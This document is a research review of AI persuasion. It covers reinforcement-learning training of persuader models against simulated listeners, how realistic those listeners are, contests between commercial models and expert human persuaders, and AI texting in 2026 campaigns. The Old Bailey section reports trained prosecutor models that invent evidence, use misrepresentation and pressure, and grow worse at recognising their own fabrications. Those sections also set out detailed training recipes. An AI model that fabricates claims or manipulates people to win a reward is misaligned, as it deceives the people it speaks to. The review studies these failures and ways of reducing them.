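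It is unknown whether the largest AI companies train their general chatbots this way. OpenAI has said it used thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, but those measure approval. Jiang and colleagues propose extending Meta's method to customer-service chatbots, with rewards such as whether the customer's problem was solved, but the system they tested only writes ads. A company that runs a popular chatbot and can also see what its users buy could get an unbiased reward by randomly varying the chatbot's replies and measuring the effect on sales.

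## Practice against simulated listeners

Companies with millions of customers can train on what those customers do. A developer without them can use another language model to simulate the listener. This model outputs a number for the listener's opinion before and after the persuader's arguments, and the difference is the reward. If a short conversation uses 10,000 tokens and running the models costs 50 cents per million tokens, each conversation costs half a cent. The 30 million chats that Barnes priced at $100 million would then cost $150,000.

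The developer can also reset a simulated listener to its exact state before a message and try a different message, as the Go programs did with board positions. But the simulated listener may not respond as a person would.

### One training loop

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, turned historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a persuasion game. They used it to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors. The training repeats these steps:

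1. The program picks one of 1,121 trials and gives the prosecutor a fixed list of the evidence.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror. A neutral juror starts with a 50% probability of convicting, and a stubborn one starts at 10%.
3. The prosecutor writes an argument. The juror replies and reports a new probability. They do this three times.
4. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.
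5. The program compares several attempts at the same trial. Training makes the arguments from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse attempts less likely.

Suppose the prosecutor makes four attempts in front of the stubborn juror, who finishes at 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. Ignoring the format bonus, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, averaging 0.45. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each reward with this average. It strongly reinforces the attempt that scored 0.7, discourages the one that scored 0.2 by the same amount, and makes much smaller adjustments for the other two. The other attempts show what would have happened if the prosecutor had argued differently, which Hackenburg and colleagues could only estimate for real people.

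Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability by an average of 0.49, and the 8-billion-parameter one by 0.37. After 100 updates, both raised it by 0.86. The juror had started at 0.1, so the average final probability was 0.96, which left almost no room for improvement. To learn more, these prosecutors would need a juror who was harder to convince.

### Whether the gains carry over to other models

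A persuader might have learned only the quirks of its practice listener. Cheng tested for this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. The persuader was Llama-3.2-3B, the listener was Llama-3.1-8B, and about 2,700 training examples came from existing collections of arguments, including online debates. The listener chose one of seven positions on a claim, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive, and the reward was the number of positions the listener moved.

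Training raised the average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Some of the improvement carried over to listeners not used in training. The gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral-7B as the listener, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B.

The choice of listener mattered much more than the training. Even the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, moved Llama by only 1.27. A high score in such a game may therefore just mean that the listener was easy to move. Success with several models is also weak evidence of success with people, because models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people don't have. Cheng recruited 45 people, but they only judged whether the simulated listener's changes of opinion looked reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

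### A reward at every turn

In both Cheng's game and the Old Bailey game, the reward depends only on the listener's final position, so it doesn't identify which of the persuader's messages helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) eases this credit assignment problem by measuring the listener after every message.

Their listener, Qwen3-14B, played people facing decisions about things like healthcare, money and work. After each of its replies, the program made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the copy three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was being persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. The program didn't need to wait for a written answer. It read the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no", subtracted one from the other,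 and averaged the results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. It then deleted the copy, so the questions couldn't influence the conversation. The reward for turn t was

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

A message that moved B from −0.4 to 0.2 earned a reward of 0.3. If the next message annoyed the listener and B fell to 0, its reward was −0.1. Over a whole conversation, the rewards added up to half the total change in B, so the persuader couldn't earn more simply by talking for longer.

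The persuader also received a reward for the final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and up to 2 points either way from a model that judged its strategy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with different parts of this reward and tested each version on 120 new scenarios:

| Reward | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 24.2% |
| Final decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
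| Turn-by-turn rewards only | 19.2% |
| All three | 52.5% |

The best untrained model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 25.8%. Turn-by-turn rewards helped partly because all the attempts at a scenario often ended in the same decision. A reward based only on the outcome is then the same for every attempt and gives GRPO no training signal, even if one attempt came much closer to success.

Doubling the weight on these rewards cancelled their benefit. Full acceptance fell to 30.0%, although the listener's final belief score was as high as before. The persuader had learned to make the listener receptive without getting a commitment. This is overoptimisation inside the simulation, and it would have been a problem even if the simulated people had been perfectly realistic.

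The successful persuader needed surprisingly little practice. It reached 52.5% after 3,840 conversations, split into 60 updates of 64 each. At Barnes's price, the same number of conversations with people would cost about $12,800. People would also have given much noisier answers, and nobody could have replayed their conversations or read their probabilities. In this experiment, simulation helped more by making each conversation more informative than by saving money.

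The trained persuader also did well with two unfamiliar listeners, winning full acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5. It had learned to ask about the listener's concerns first, which it did in about 80% of its opening messages, and to propose detailed plans and ask for commitments later.

The researchers had built a theory of persuasion into the listeners, so that advice may not be as good as it sounds. Each listener had a hidden reason for resisting and was instructed to resist more when the persuader was pushy or repeated itself. Asking questions is an obvious way to discover a hidden reason. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told models to draw out real people's views before arguing, the models became less persuasive. Their topics were political, so the same approach might still work for personal decisions. Even so, a persuader trained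 in simulation can learn its designers' ideas about people, and it will be rewarded for acting on them whether or not they are true.

### Inventing evidence

As the Old Bailey prosecutors became more persuasive, they also made up more evidence. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model could identify claims with no basis in it. Against the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. Both prosecutors also invented more claims when they tried to sell house viewings or give nutrition advice, which they had never practised.

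Like a survey of real people, the reward didn't distinguish between true and false claims that worked. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations, adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Logical arguments were also associated with success, so honest persuasion was possible.

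The juror may have been easier to fool than a person, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent evidence didn't help it persuade people. In the Old Bailey study, the same model served as both juror and auditor. As a juror it was often persuaded by inventions that it could evidently recognise when asked to check them against the evidence.

The prosecutors did not always know that the claims they invented were false. The researchers showed them some of these claims and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising the inventions, even though the inventions became easier to spot. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Training had therefore weakened their understanding of the evidence as well as encouraging them to misuse it.

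Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the prosecutors' use of misleading or coercive tactics. Training the prosecutors on honest examples beforehand helped at first, but the effect wore off as they practised. Teaching them to detect inventions made them nearly perfect at detection but hardly changed their use of the tactics. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic worked better. After 200 updates, the prosecutors used the tactics about 55% less than at the start, but the prosecutors' effect on the juror had grown by only 26% to 27%. Without the penalty, it had grown by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced the tactics further and allowed gains of 31% and 48.5%.

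### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion tests whether models can write persuasive text, not whether they respond to it as people do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) examined the second question in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, using a system called PersuasionTrace. They collected 255 sessions with human participants, most of whom GPT-5 tried to persuade, and asked many of them for their opinion after every message as well as before and after the conversation.

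People's opinions moved unevenly. In the sessions that the researchers grouped by pattern, about half of the participants barely moved. The rest moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points on average from where they started.

The researchers then had GPT-5 argue with simulated listeners, and compared it with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the listener, its beliefs shifted more in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5. In one conversation, the listener began with almost no belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5 argued against censorship and left the listener's belief at about 3%. The naive persuader kept repeating that the claim was false, but the listener's belief moved in the wrong direction, rising to 92%.

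When the researchers compared the naive persuader with five leading models, it came second with the ordinary simulated listener and first when they also told the listener how its beliefs were connected. Training against either listener could therefore produce a persuader that just repeats itself. The Old Bailey prosecutors may have begun learning to do this, since one of the lines they learned was "I urge you to update your belief".

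Simulated listeners can also favour one side. The listener given a description of its beliefs moved from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 99% and GPT-5 argued against this, it stayed at 99%. A persuader would get very different rewards for equally good arguments, depending on which side it argued.

Moore and colleagues built a better listener by tracking its beliefs outside the language model. For each claim, they drew up a small network linking it to an average of three or four related beliefs. For example, the claim that social media makes people stupid might depend on whether short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs they support. A fixed rule then updates the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. The naive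 persuader came last with this listener.

A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the network listener 81.3 out of 100, the ordinary listener 64.7 and the real people 80.0. These scores deserve some caution because a model gave them. The listeners also tried to reproduce the beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions, and their average errors were almost the same, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary listener. The network fixed some obvious faults, but it was hardly any better at predicting how a particular person would respond.

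Other evidence is mixed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a model that had the same background information, starting opinion and messages from peers. The participants moved only slightly, towards more balanced positions, and the models struggled to reproduce such changes, as the title states. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), simulated people based on participants' descriptions of themselves gave similar results to the participants. But a judge model scored both sets of conversations, so the agreement doesn't show that the simulated people changed their beliefs as much as the real ones did.

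Developers also have to decide how resistant a simulated person should be, and there is no natural setting. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) told simulated donors to resist, but dropped the instruction because the donors became repetitive and biased. *MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Baidu, found that simulated customers tended to refuse unless the instructions clearly defined when they should accept.

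### Listeners that follow equations

Psychologists and economists have written equations for common ways in which people misjudge evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used these to control simulated jurors, again in trials from the Old Bailey. One of the equations, Grether's model, can be written as

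odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if the defendant were innocent. Suppose a juror starts with a 20% belief in guilt, or odds of 0.25, and hears evidence of strength 4. When α and β are both 1, the juror follows the laws of probability and ends with odds of 1, or a 50% belief. With β at 0.5 and α still at 1, the juror underreacts to the evidence and ends at 33%. Another equation averages the old belief and the correct new one. With equal weights, this juror ends at 35%.

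Large models could follow such equations fairly well when the researchers included them in the instructions, but small models could not. Because an equation gives an exact answer, the researchers could train the small models with a verifiable reward, which increased as a model's stated belief got closer to the correct number. This training reduced the average error by 26.5% on settings the models hadn't trained on.

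Persuaders trained against a mixture of these jurors produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than persuaders trained only against jurors who followed the laws of probability, including when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Training against varied jurors can therefore stop a persuader from relying on one kind of listener. The result doesn't establish that the mixture resembles a real population, since a simulated juror can follow an equation perfectly even if no human does.

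The researchers also compared simulations with 56,623 real cases. For each court session, they estimated the settings of Grether's model that best fitted the verdicts and gave them to a language model. With stronger language models, this matched the real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% better than describing the judge's character did. Past decisions can make a simulation more realistic, but they don't show what the court would have decided if a lawyer had used different words, which a persuader needs to know.

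### Tests on people

Cheng, Wei and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all tested their trained persuaders only on other models. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a persuader by reinforcement learning on a simulated listener's change of belief and then measures how much it persuades real people compared with a control group. Moore and colleagues list such an experiment as future work.

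*Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) describes a related system that learned to choose strategies by practising on varied simulated users. Twenty crowdworkers then talked to it and two competing systems about prices and charitable donations, producing 50 conversations for each. With success rates near 50%, samples of this size can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 28 percentage points.

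For Baidu's system, Li and colleagues generated conversations between a sales agent and simulated customers, who were given star signs and personality types to make them more varied. They trained a voice model on these conversations and used it to sell insurance to real customers. It converted 2.24% of them, compared with 1.83% for the older system, a relative increase of 22.4%. This suggests that simulated practice can at least produce a usable salesperson. However, the older system used a separate program to turn text into speech, while the new one worked directly with sound, so customers may have responded to a more natural voice rather than better persuasion.

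Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, tested the same persuaders on simulated and real listeners. The persuaders had to convince residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrived. One persuader, also called DiPS, had learned which style of persuasion to use at each moment from earlier conversations in which experimenters played the residents. Its main competitor was a language model with no special training.

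| Persuader | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | Human role-players who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 | 44 of 54 |

The ranking reversed, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected the system that did slightly better with people. But that difference was only two conversations, and the participants were playing assigned characters rather than facing a real fire. The study is a reason to distrust rankings from simulations, but it doesn't establish that DiPS was better.

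The missing experiment would be cheap. By the earlier calculation, about 300 conversations with each of two persuaders would be enough to detect a difference of 3.5 points, at a total cost of about £1,700. Comparing one of the trained prosecutors with its untrained version would cost less, because the trials are short. Researchers would need to protect participants from invented claims, at least by correcting those claims afterwards.

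### What real conversations could add

Simulated listeners may already supply the cheaply collected training signal that sceptics say is missing. Persuaders train quickly against them, and the gains carry over to models the persuaders weren't trained against. The same arguments also seem to work on most people, so a simulation would only have to reproduce the average response, not each individual's. However, the persuaders may be learning tricks that work only on models. The repetition results make this the more likely outcome when a developer simply tells a language model to act like a person, but they don't rule out success with a better simulation.

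A rough calculation shows how much the simulation's accuracy matters. Suppose the true effects of possible strategies on people have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the simulation's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects. The best of 1,000 strategies in the simulation would score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but with people it would be only about 0.3 × 3.2 × 2, or 1.9 points, better than average. Choosing the best of just 12 strategies with a perfect measure would gain about 3.3 points. If the correlation were 0.7, the simulation would gain about 4.5 points, and practicing against it would be well worthwhile. If the correlation were negative, as it might be for a simulated listener that rewards repetition, more practice would make the persuader worse.

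Developers can raise the correlation by training the simulation on real conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was a simple version of such a simulation, since it predicted both how far a person's view would move and what they would write next. Its success in choosing replies for the Llama models is the best evidence that a simulation grounded in human data can improve persuasion of real people, although the reward model wasn't used to train the persuader.

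A full simulation based on such data could let a persuader replay conversations, try many answers to the same objection and get feedback at every turn. The persuader could learn more from each human conversation, but the simulation couldn't supply facts about people that the conversations never recorded. If it were based on surveys taken immediately after a chat, it would reproduce any answers people gave out of politeness, and it couldn't show which effects last a month. It would also be least reliable for tactics that nobody had tried on a person, which are the tactics a persuader would need to discover to go far beyond existing human and AI persuaders. The developer would therefore have to keep testing new tactics on people and adding the results to the simulation.

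## General-purpose models against expert human persuaders

Researchers have already tested ordinary commercial models against some of the best human persuaders they could hire. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees, and describe them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

### How the contest worked

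The first three experiments followed much the same plan as the 2025 *Science* study, with ten positions on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The main difference was that each persuadee talked to either a person or an AI, without knowing which.

The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- **Members of the public.** The researchers recruited 132 people through Prolific to match the UK population.
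- **Tournament winners.** In a separate contest, 1,154 Prolific workers competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top 10%, and 87 took part.
- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, choosing the ones they expected to argue best.
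- **Professional canvassers.** These 19 people worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

The best performer in each of the last three groups won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging more than £8, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The next table shows each group's effect relative to the control group.

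| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

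The AI moved people by about 12.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over each group of human persuaders is roughly 1.5 points either way, so the leads are very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI was ahead on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the position they were given, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

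Averages could hide a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers estimated every human persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Each estimate rests on only about 13 conversations, too few to identify one exceptional person with confidence. The contest didn't include anyone like Linch's example of peak human ability, Bill Clinton talking face-to-face, but the AI did beat world-class debaters who had prepared for weeks.

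The fourth experiment measured donations. Persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm's fundraisers had collected £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to Claude gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or about 15p each. (The first version of the paper, which Clark described in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research, put the difference at 10.8 points.)

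Persuadees also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in a questionnaire, although its instructions mentioned only one of them. Claude may have had a wide range of skills, but people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it more highly. The donations are better evidence because they cost people money, though only pennies. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that this ability may be harder to turn into influence outside experiments.

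### Superhuman without a persuasion reward

These results meet the modest definition of superhuman persuasion, because the models beat the best human persuaders tested on the same task. No company has reported training any of these models on measured changes of belief. The sceptics' fifth premise, that other training does little to improve persuasion, is therefore wrong for short text conversations about policy.

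Measured belief change did make one small contribution. In the policy experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, because this instruction had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study. In that study, it was 2.3 points more effective than simply telling a model to be persuasive. If it added as much here, the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters would have been about 2.3 points without it. Finding such an instruction only requires testing a handful of them, which is far cheaper for a developer than training a model on millions of conversations.

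The contest may show that persuasion needs no special training signal, because general training already produces superhuman persuaders and will produce better ones as models improve. Or the models may argue no better than a skilled person and win partly because they can write far more in the same time. If so, the contest shows little about whether training can improve persuasive skill.

### The test at human speed

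The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began in less than a second.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed most of this advantage by making some of the AI persuaders wait an average of about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their replies to an average of about 51 words. Forty-three of the debaters returned after extra coaching and now had an effect of 9.7 points. The unrestricted AI beat them by 4.1 points. The restricted AI's lead over them was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

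The restriction cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered persuadees' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by only about half as much, and they thought the restricted AI seemed more human. We would expect this if the AI's lead came mainly from information rather than charm.

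The restricted AI and the coached debaters were not perfectly matched on length. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to bring the final average into line, but individual replies could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. The AI's conversations also averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. Coaching had led the debaters to write about ten more words per message, but multiplying the averages still gives the AI slightly more text per conversation, at roughly 330 words compared with 290.

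The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply might make people lose interest even if the replies are good. No one had trained these models to persuade in 50 words, either. A model that normally writes long answers may be worse at short ones than it would be with training.

Still, the tie is good evidence that the models' skill per word was close to that of the best human group. That is a high standard, because the debaters had spent about 16 hours researching issues they chose themselves, while the AI had only its general training and instructions. On an issue the debaters didn't know, the restricted AI might well have won.

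### How far volume explains the lead

Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what extra claims are worth. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to 4.6. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, the difference between the uncoached debaters (3 claims, 8.3 points) and the unrestricted AI (37 claims, 12.9 points) gives

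change in effect = 1.8 × ln(new number of claims / old number of claims)

Each doubling then adds about 1.3 points. The formula predicts that coaching would add 0.8 points, close to the 1.0 the researchers observed. But it also predicts that the restricted AI, with 12 claims, would beat the coached debaters by about 1.8 points, and they tied. The debaters seem to have made each claim more persuasive, perhaps by choosing better ones or explaining them more fully. The number of claims therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though it fits the averages well.

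A more direct test of volume comes from a different kind of persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had AI models argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of their two experiments, the ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. They then told the AI to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive:

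| Version | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 points |
| Brief | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 points |

Halving the length did no detectable harm, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points. The formula above predicts a loss of only 0.7 points from dropping a third of the claims. The brief version also wrote about twice as many words per conversation as the debaters did. The result therefore doesn't contradict the test at human speed, but it suggests that a model can drop many of its words with little loss.

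Removing the evidence reduced the AI's effect much more. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI succeeds mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and that people might be similarly effective with comparable evidence.

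Persuaders also have to find that evidence before they can type it. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked may cite a shadow in a particular photograph, and few people could explain that shadow without looking it up. The debaters avoided much of this problem because they knew the ten policy positions weeks in advance. In everyday arguments, where nobody can prepare for every topic, the AI's broad knowledge might give it a larger lead than it had in the contest.

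Making a message longer without adding relevant information may do very little to make it more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, the length of the answers did not predict how persuasive they were. But the other features the researchers varied also affected length, so their analysis can't isolate the effect of length.

### How much further volume can go

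Newer models seem to put more facts into their messages without anyone training them to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model the same persuasion instructions as the 2025 *Science* study, on some of the same issues. The newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, up from an average of 0.70 in the earlier study. The comparison wasn't controlled, so something other than the model may explain part of the increase. If the earlier formula held, 2.9 times as many claims would add about 1.9 points.

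That growth can't continue for long in a conversation of the same length, because people have to read the replies. At 294 words per reply and 6.5 turns, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about eight minutes to read them, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the model wrote twice as much, reading alone would take longer than the whole conversation. Further progress would have to come from choosing better facts or presenting them better, and a persuasion reward might help teach a model to do that. The sceptical argument could therefore still hold for the next stage of improvement, although it didn't hold for this one.

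The AI would also lose most of its advantage in volume if the debates were spoken. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people usually speak at around 150, so they could deliver more than four times as much information. The AI would have to slow down enough for the listener to follow, although it could still recall facts faster.

There is little direct evidence about speech. Metro's *Onderzoek* (2026), a Dutch newspaper report, describes a University of Cambridge study in which some people talked to an AI about immigration and others watched a video of a person. Both persuaded people, and the researchers found no significant difference. But a person in a video can't answer objections, and the result doesn't show that the two were equally effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests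 that seeing and hearing the speaker adds little. That comparison doesn't show whether debaters would benefit from being able to say more in the time available.

### What the debaters learned from feedback

The coaching before the second experiment partly tested whether people can learn from a belief-change signal. The 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them their earlier conversations and how much each one had changed the persuadee's belief. They could see what the AI would have said instead at any point in a conversation, read its instructions, and practise against it.

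They then argued for the same positions again and did 1.0 point better. The confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain might have been zero, or as large as the 2.3 points that the 2025 study's reward model added to the Llama models. The signal may have been too weak for the debaters to improve more, or they may have had too little practice or little left to learn.

The signal was certainly weak for one person. Each debater had about 18 earlier conversations to study, and persuadees' answers varied by around 15 points for reasons unrelated to the debater. Suppose a debater had used a tactic in nine of the 18 conversations, and it truly added 2 points. Those nine conversations would have the higher average only about 61% of the time, so the debater would often misjudge which tactics worked.

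But the tool also offered examples of what a better persuader would have written, and those examples don't have this noise. The debaters seem to have learned from the AI's style, since they wrote longer messages and made more claims. They couldn't copy most of what made it effective, though, because they had to type everything themselves. Their gain was about what we would expect from the extra claims alone. The modest result of coaching is therefore due to human typing speed at least as much as to any weakness in the feedback.

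Lack of practice is harder to assess. Even after coaching, the debaters had completed only about 25 conversations in the contest's format, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. The canvassers had far more experience, but they were about as persuasive on policy as the tournament winners. They also lost when raising money for a charity their firm knew well. But most of their experience was probably in person, so it may not have helped them much in a text conversation.

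People also learn less from experience than it seems when results are noisy. Suppose 5% of the people a canvasser talks to agree to donate, and a new approach would raise this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the canvasser would need about 16,000 conversations, half with each approach. That is more than most of the canvassers had had in their entire careers, and it would test only one new approach. A company, however, can train one model on the combined results of millions of conversations. The 2025 reward model learned from 56,283 conversations, about 3,000 times as many as each debater could study, and it did find something useful. Feedback that is too noisy for a person to learn from may therefore still be good enough to train an AI.

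The possibility of a low ceiling depends on how much persuaders really differ. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the chance that a new person from each group would beat the AI. The chance was highest for tournament winners, at 0.09%. If ability follows a bell curve, the AI is about 3.1 standard deviations above the winners' average. That gap is about 6 points, so one standard deviation is about 2 points. A persuader better than 84% of tournament winners would therefore have an effect of about 9 points, compared with 7 for the average winner.

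Small differences between human persuaders could mean that skill matters little, or that nobody has had good enough feedback to become much better than everyone else. The unrestricted AI moved listeners further than any of the human persuaders did, but this doesn't show that anyone could do so in 300 words. The coached debaters and the restricted AI had learned in completely different ways, yet they had almost the same effect. This could be because a few hundred words can move people only so far, but it could equally be a coincidence.

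An experiment could test whether persuasive skill per word has a low ceiling or models just haven't been trained to improve it. A developer would train a model on measured belief change, with messages limited to 50 words, then compare it with the same model without that training, under the same limit. If the training made a clear difference, skill per word could rise above the best human level tested. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 1-point difference would cost about £20,600, not counting the training.

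### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people whom an AI or a human had tried to persuade five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' average effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', but the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

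Earlier follow-ups found that more of the effect remained, but they took place much sooner after the conversation. After a month, about 40% remained in the 2025 *Science* study, and Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about a third remained in an experiment on US voters. The experiments differ in other ways, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve, but together they suggest that most of the effect of a short conversation is gone within a year.

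The follow-up strengthens the case for a special training signal. General training produced models that were better than experts at shifting the answers people gave a few minutes later, but little of the change lasted with either. Training the same models on immediate answers might only improve the part of the effect that fades. A reward for the lasting part would be slow and expensive to collect because so little of the effect is left to measure months later.

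How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. Someone asking for a donation needs the effect to last only until the end of the conversation. A campaign that talks to voters six months before an election needs it to last until they vote, or has to talk to them again. An AI could easily repeat the conversation every week, but each person in these experiments discussed a given issue only once, so the results can't show whether repetition would make the change last.

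## Persuasion attempts outside experiments

Anyone can rent an AI system that can out-argue champion debaters, and political campaigns and governments have good reasons to use one. In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs that they were doing so successfully and found almost none. Some of the evidence for this is much stronger than the rest.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the months before the US midterm elections, some campaigns had chatbots text voters, much as the AI persuaders did in the experiments. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of targeted voters in one campaign responded, a figure from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The candidate was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in heavily Republican West Virginia. His team sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot.

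According to CBS News, Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, said that 10–20% of people who reply stay for an hour or more. Tadepalli repeats this figure, but Santalucia was talking about people who reply in general, not about Parsi's campaign. An hour of texting may also involve only a few minutes of attention, since people put their phones down between messages.

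The low response rate seems typical. Vector reported more than 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Santalucia said 5–10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if many people replied once and stopped, or if Vector texted the same people several times.

These rates mostly measure how many people are willing to start a conversation, and the AI may have little to do with that. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI replies once the voter answers. No campaign appears to have published a comparison of the later opinions of voters it texted with those of a control group.

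When few people reply to a campaign's texts, a superhuman persuader is hard to tell apart from a good one, and both appear to have almost no effect. If the laboratory results carried over in full, an AI would move everyone who replied by 12.9 points and an elite debater would move them by 8.3. With a response rate of 1.7%, the average effect on everyone who got a text would be 0.22 points for the AI and 0.14 for the debater. To detect that difference by surveying everyone it had texted, a campaign would need about 600,000 people in each group.

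### Advertising and the election result

According to Tadepalli, campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

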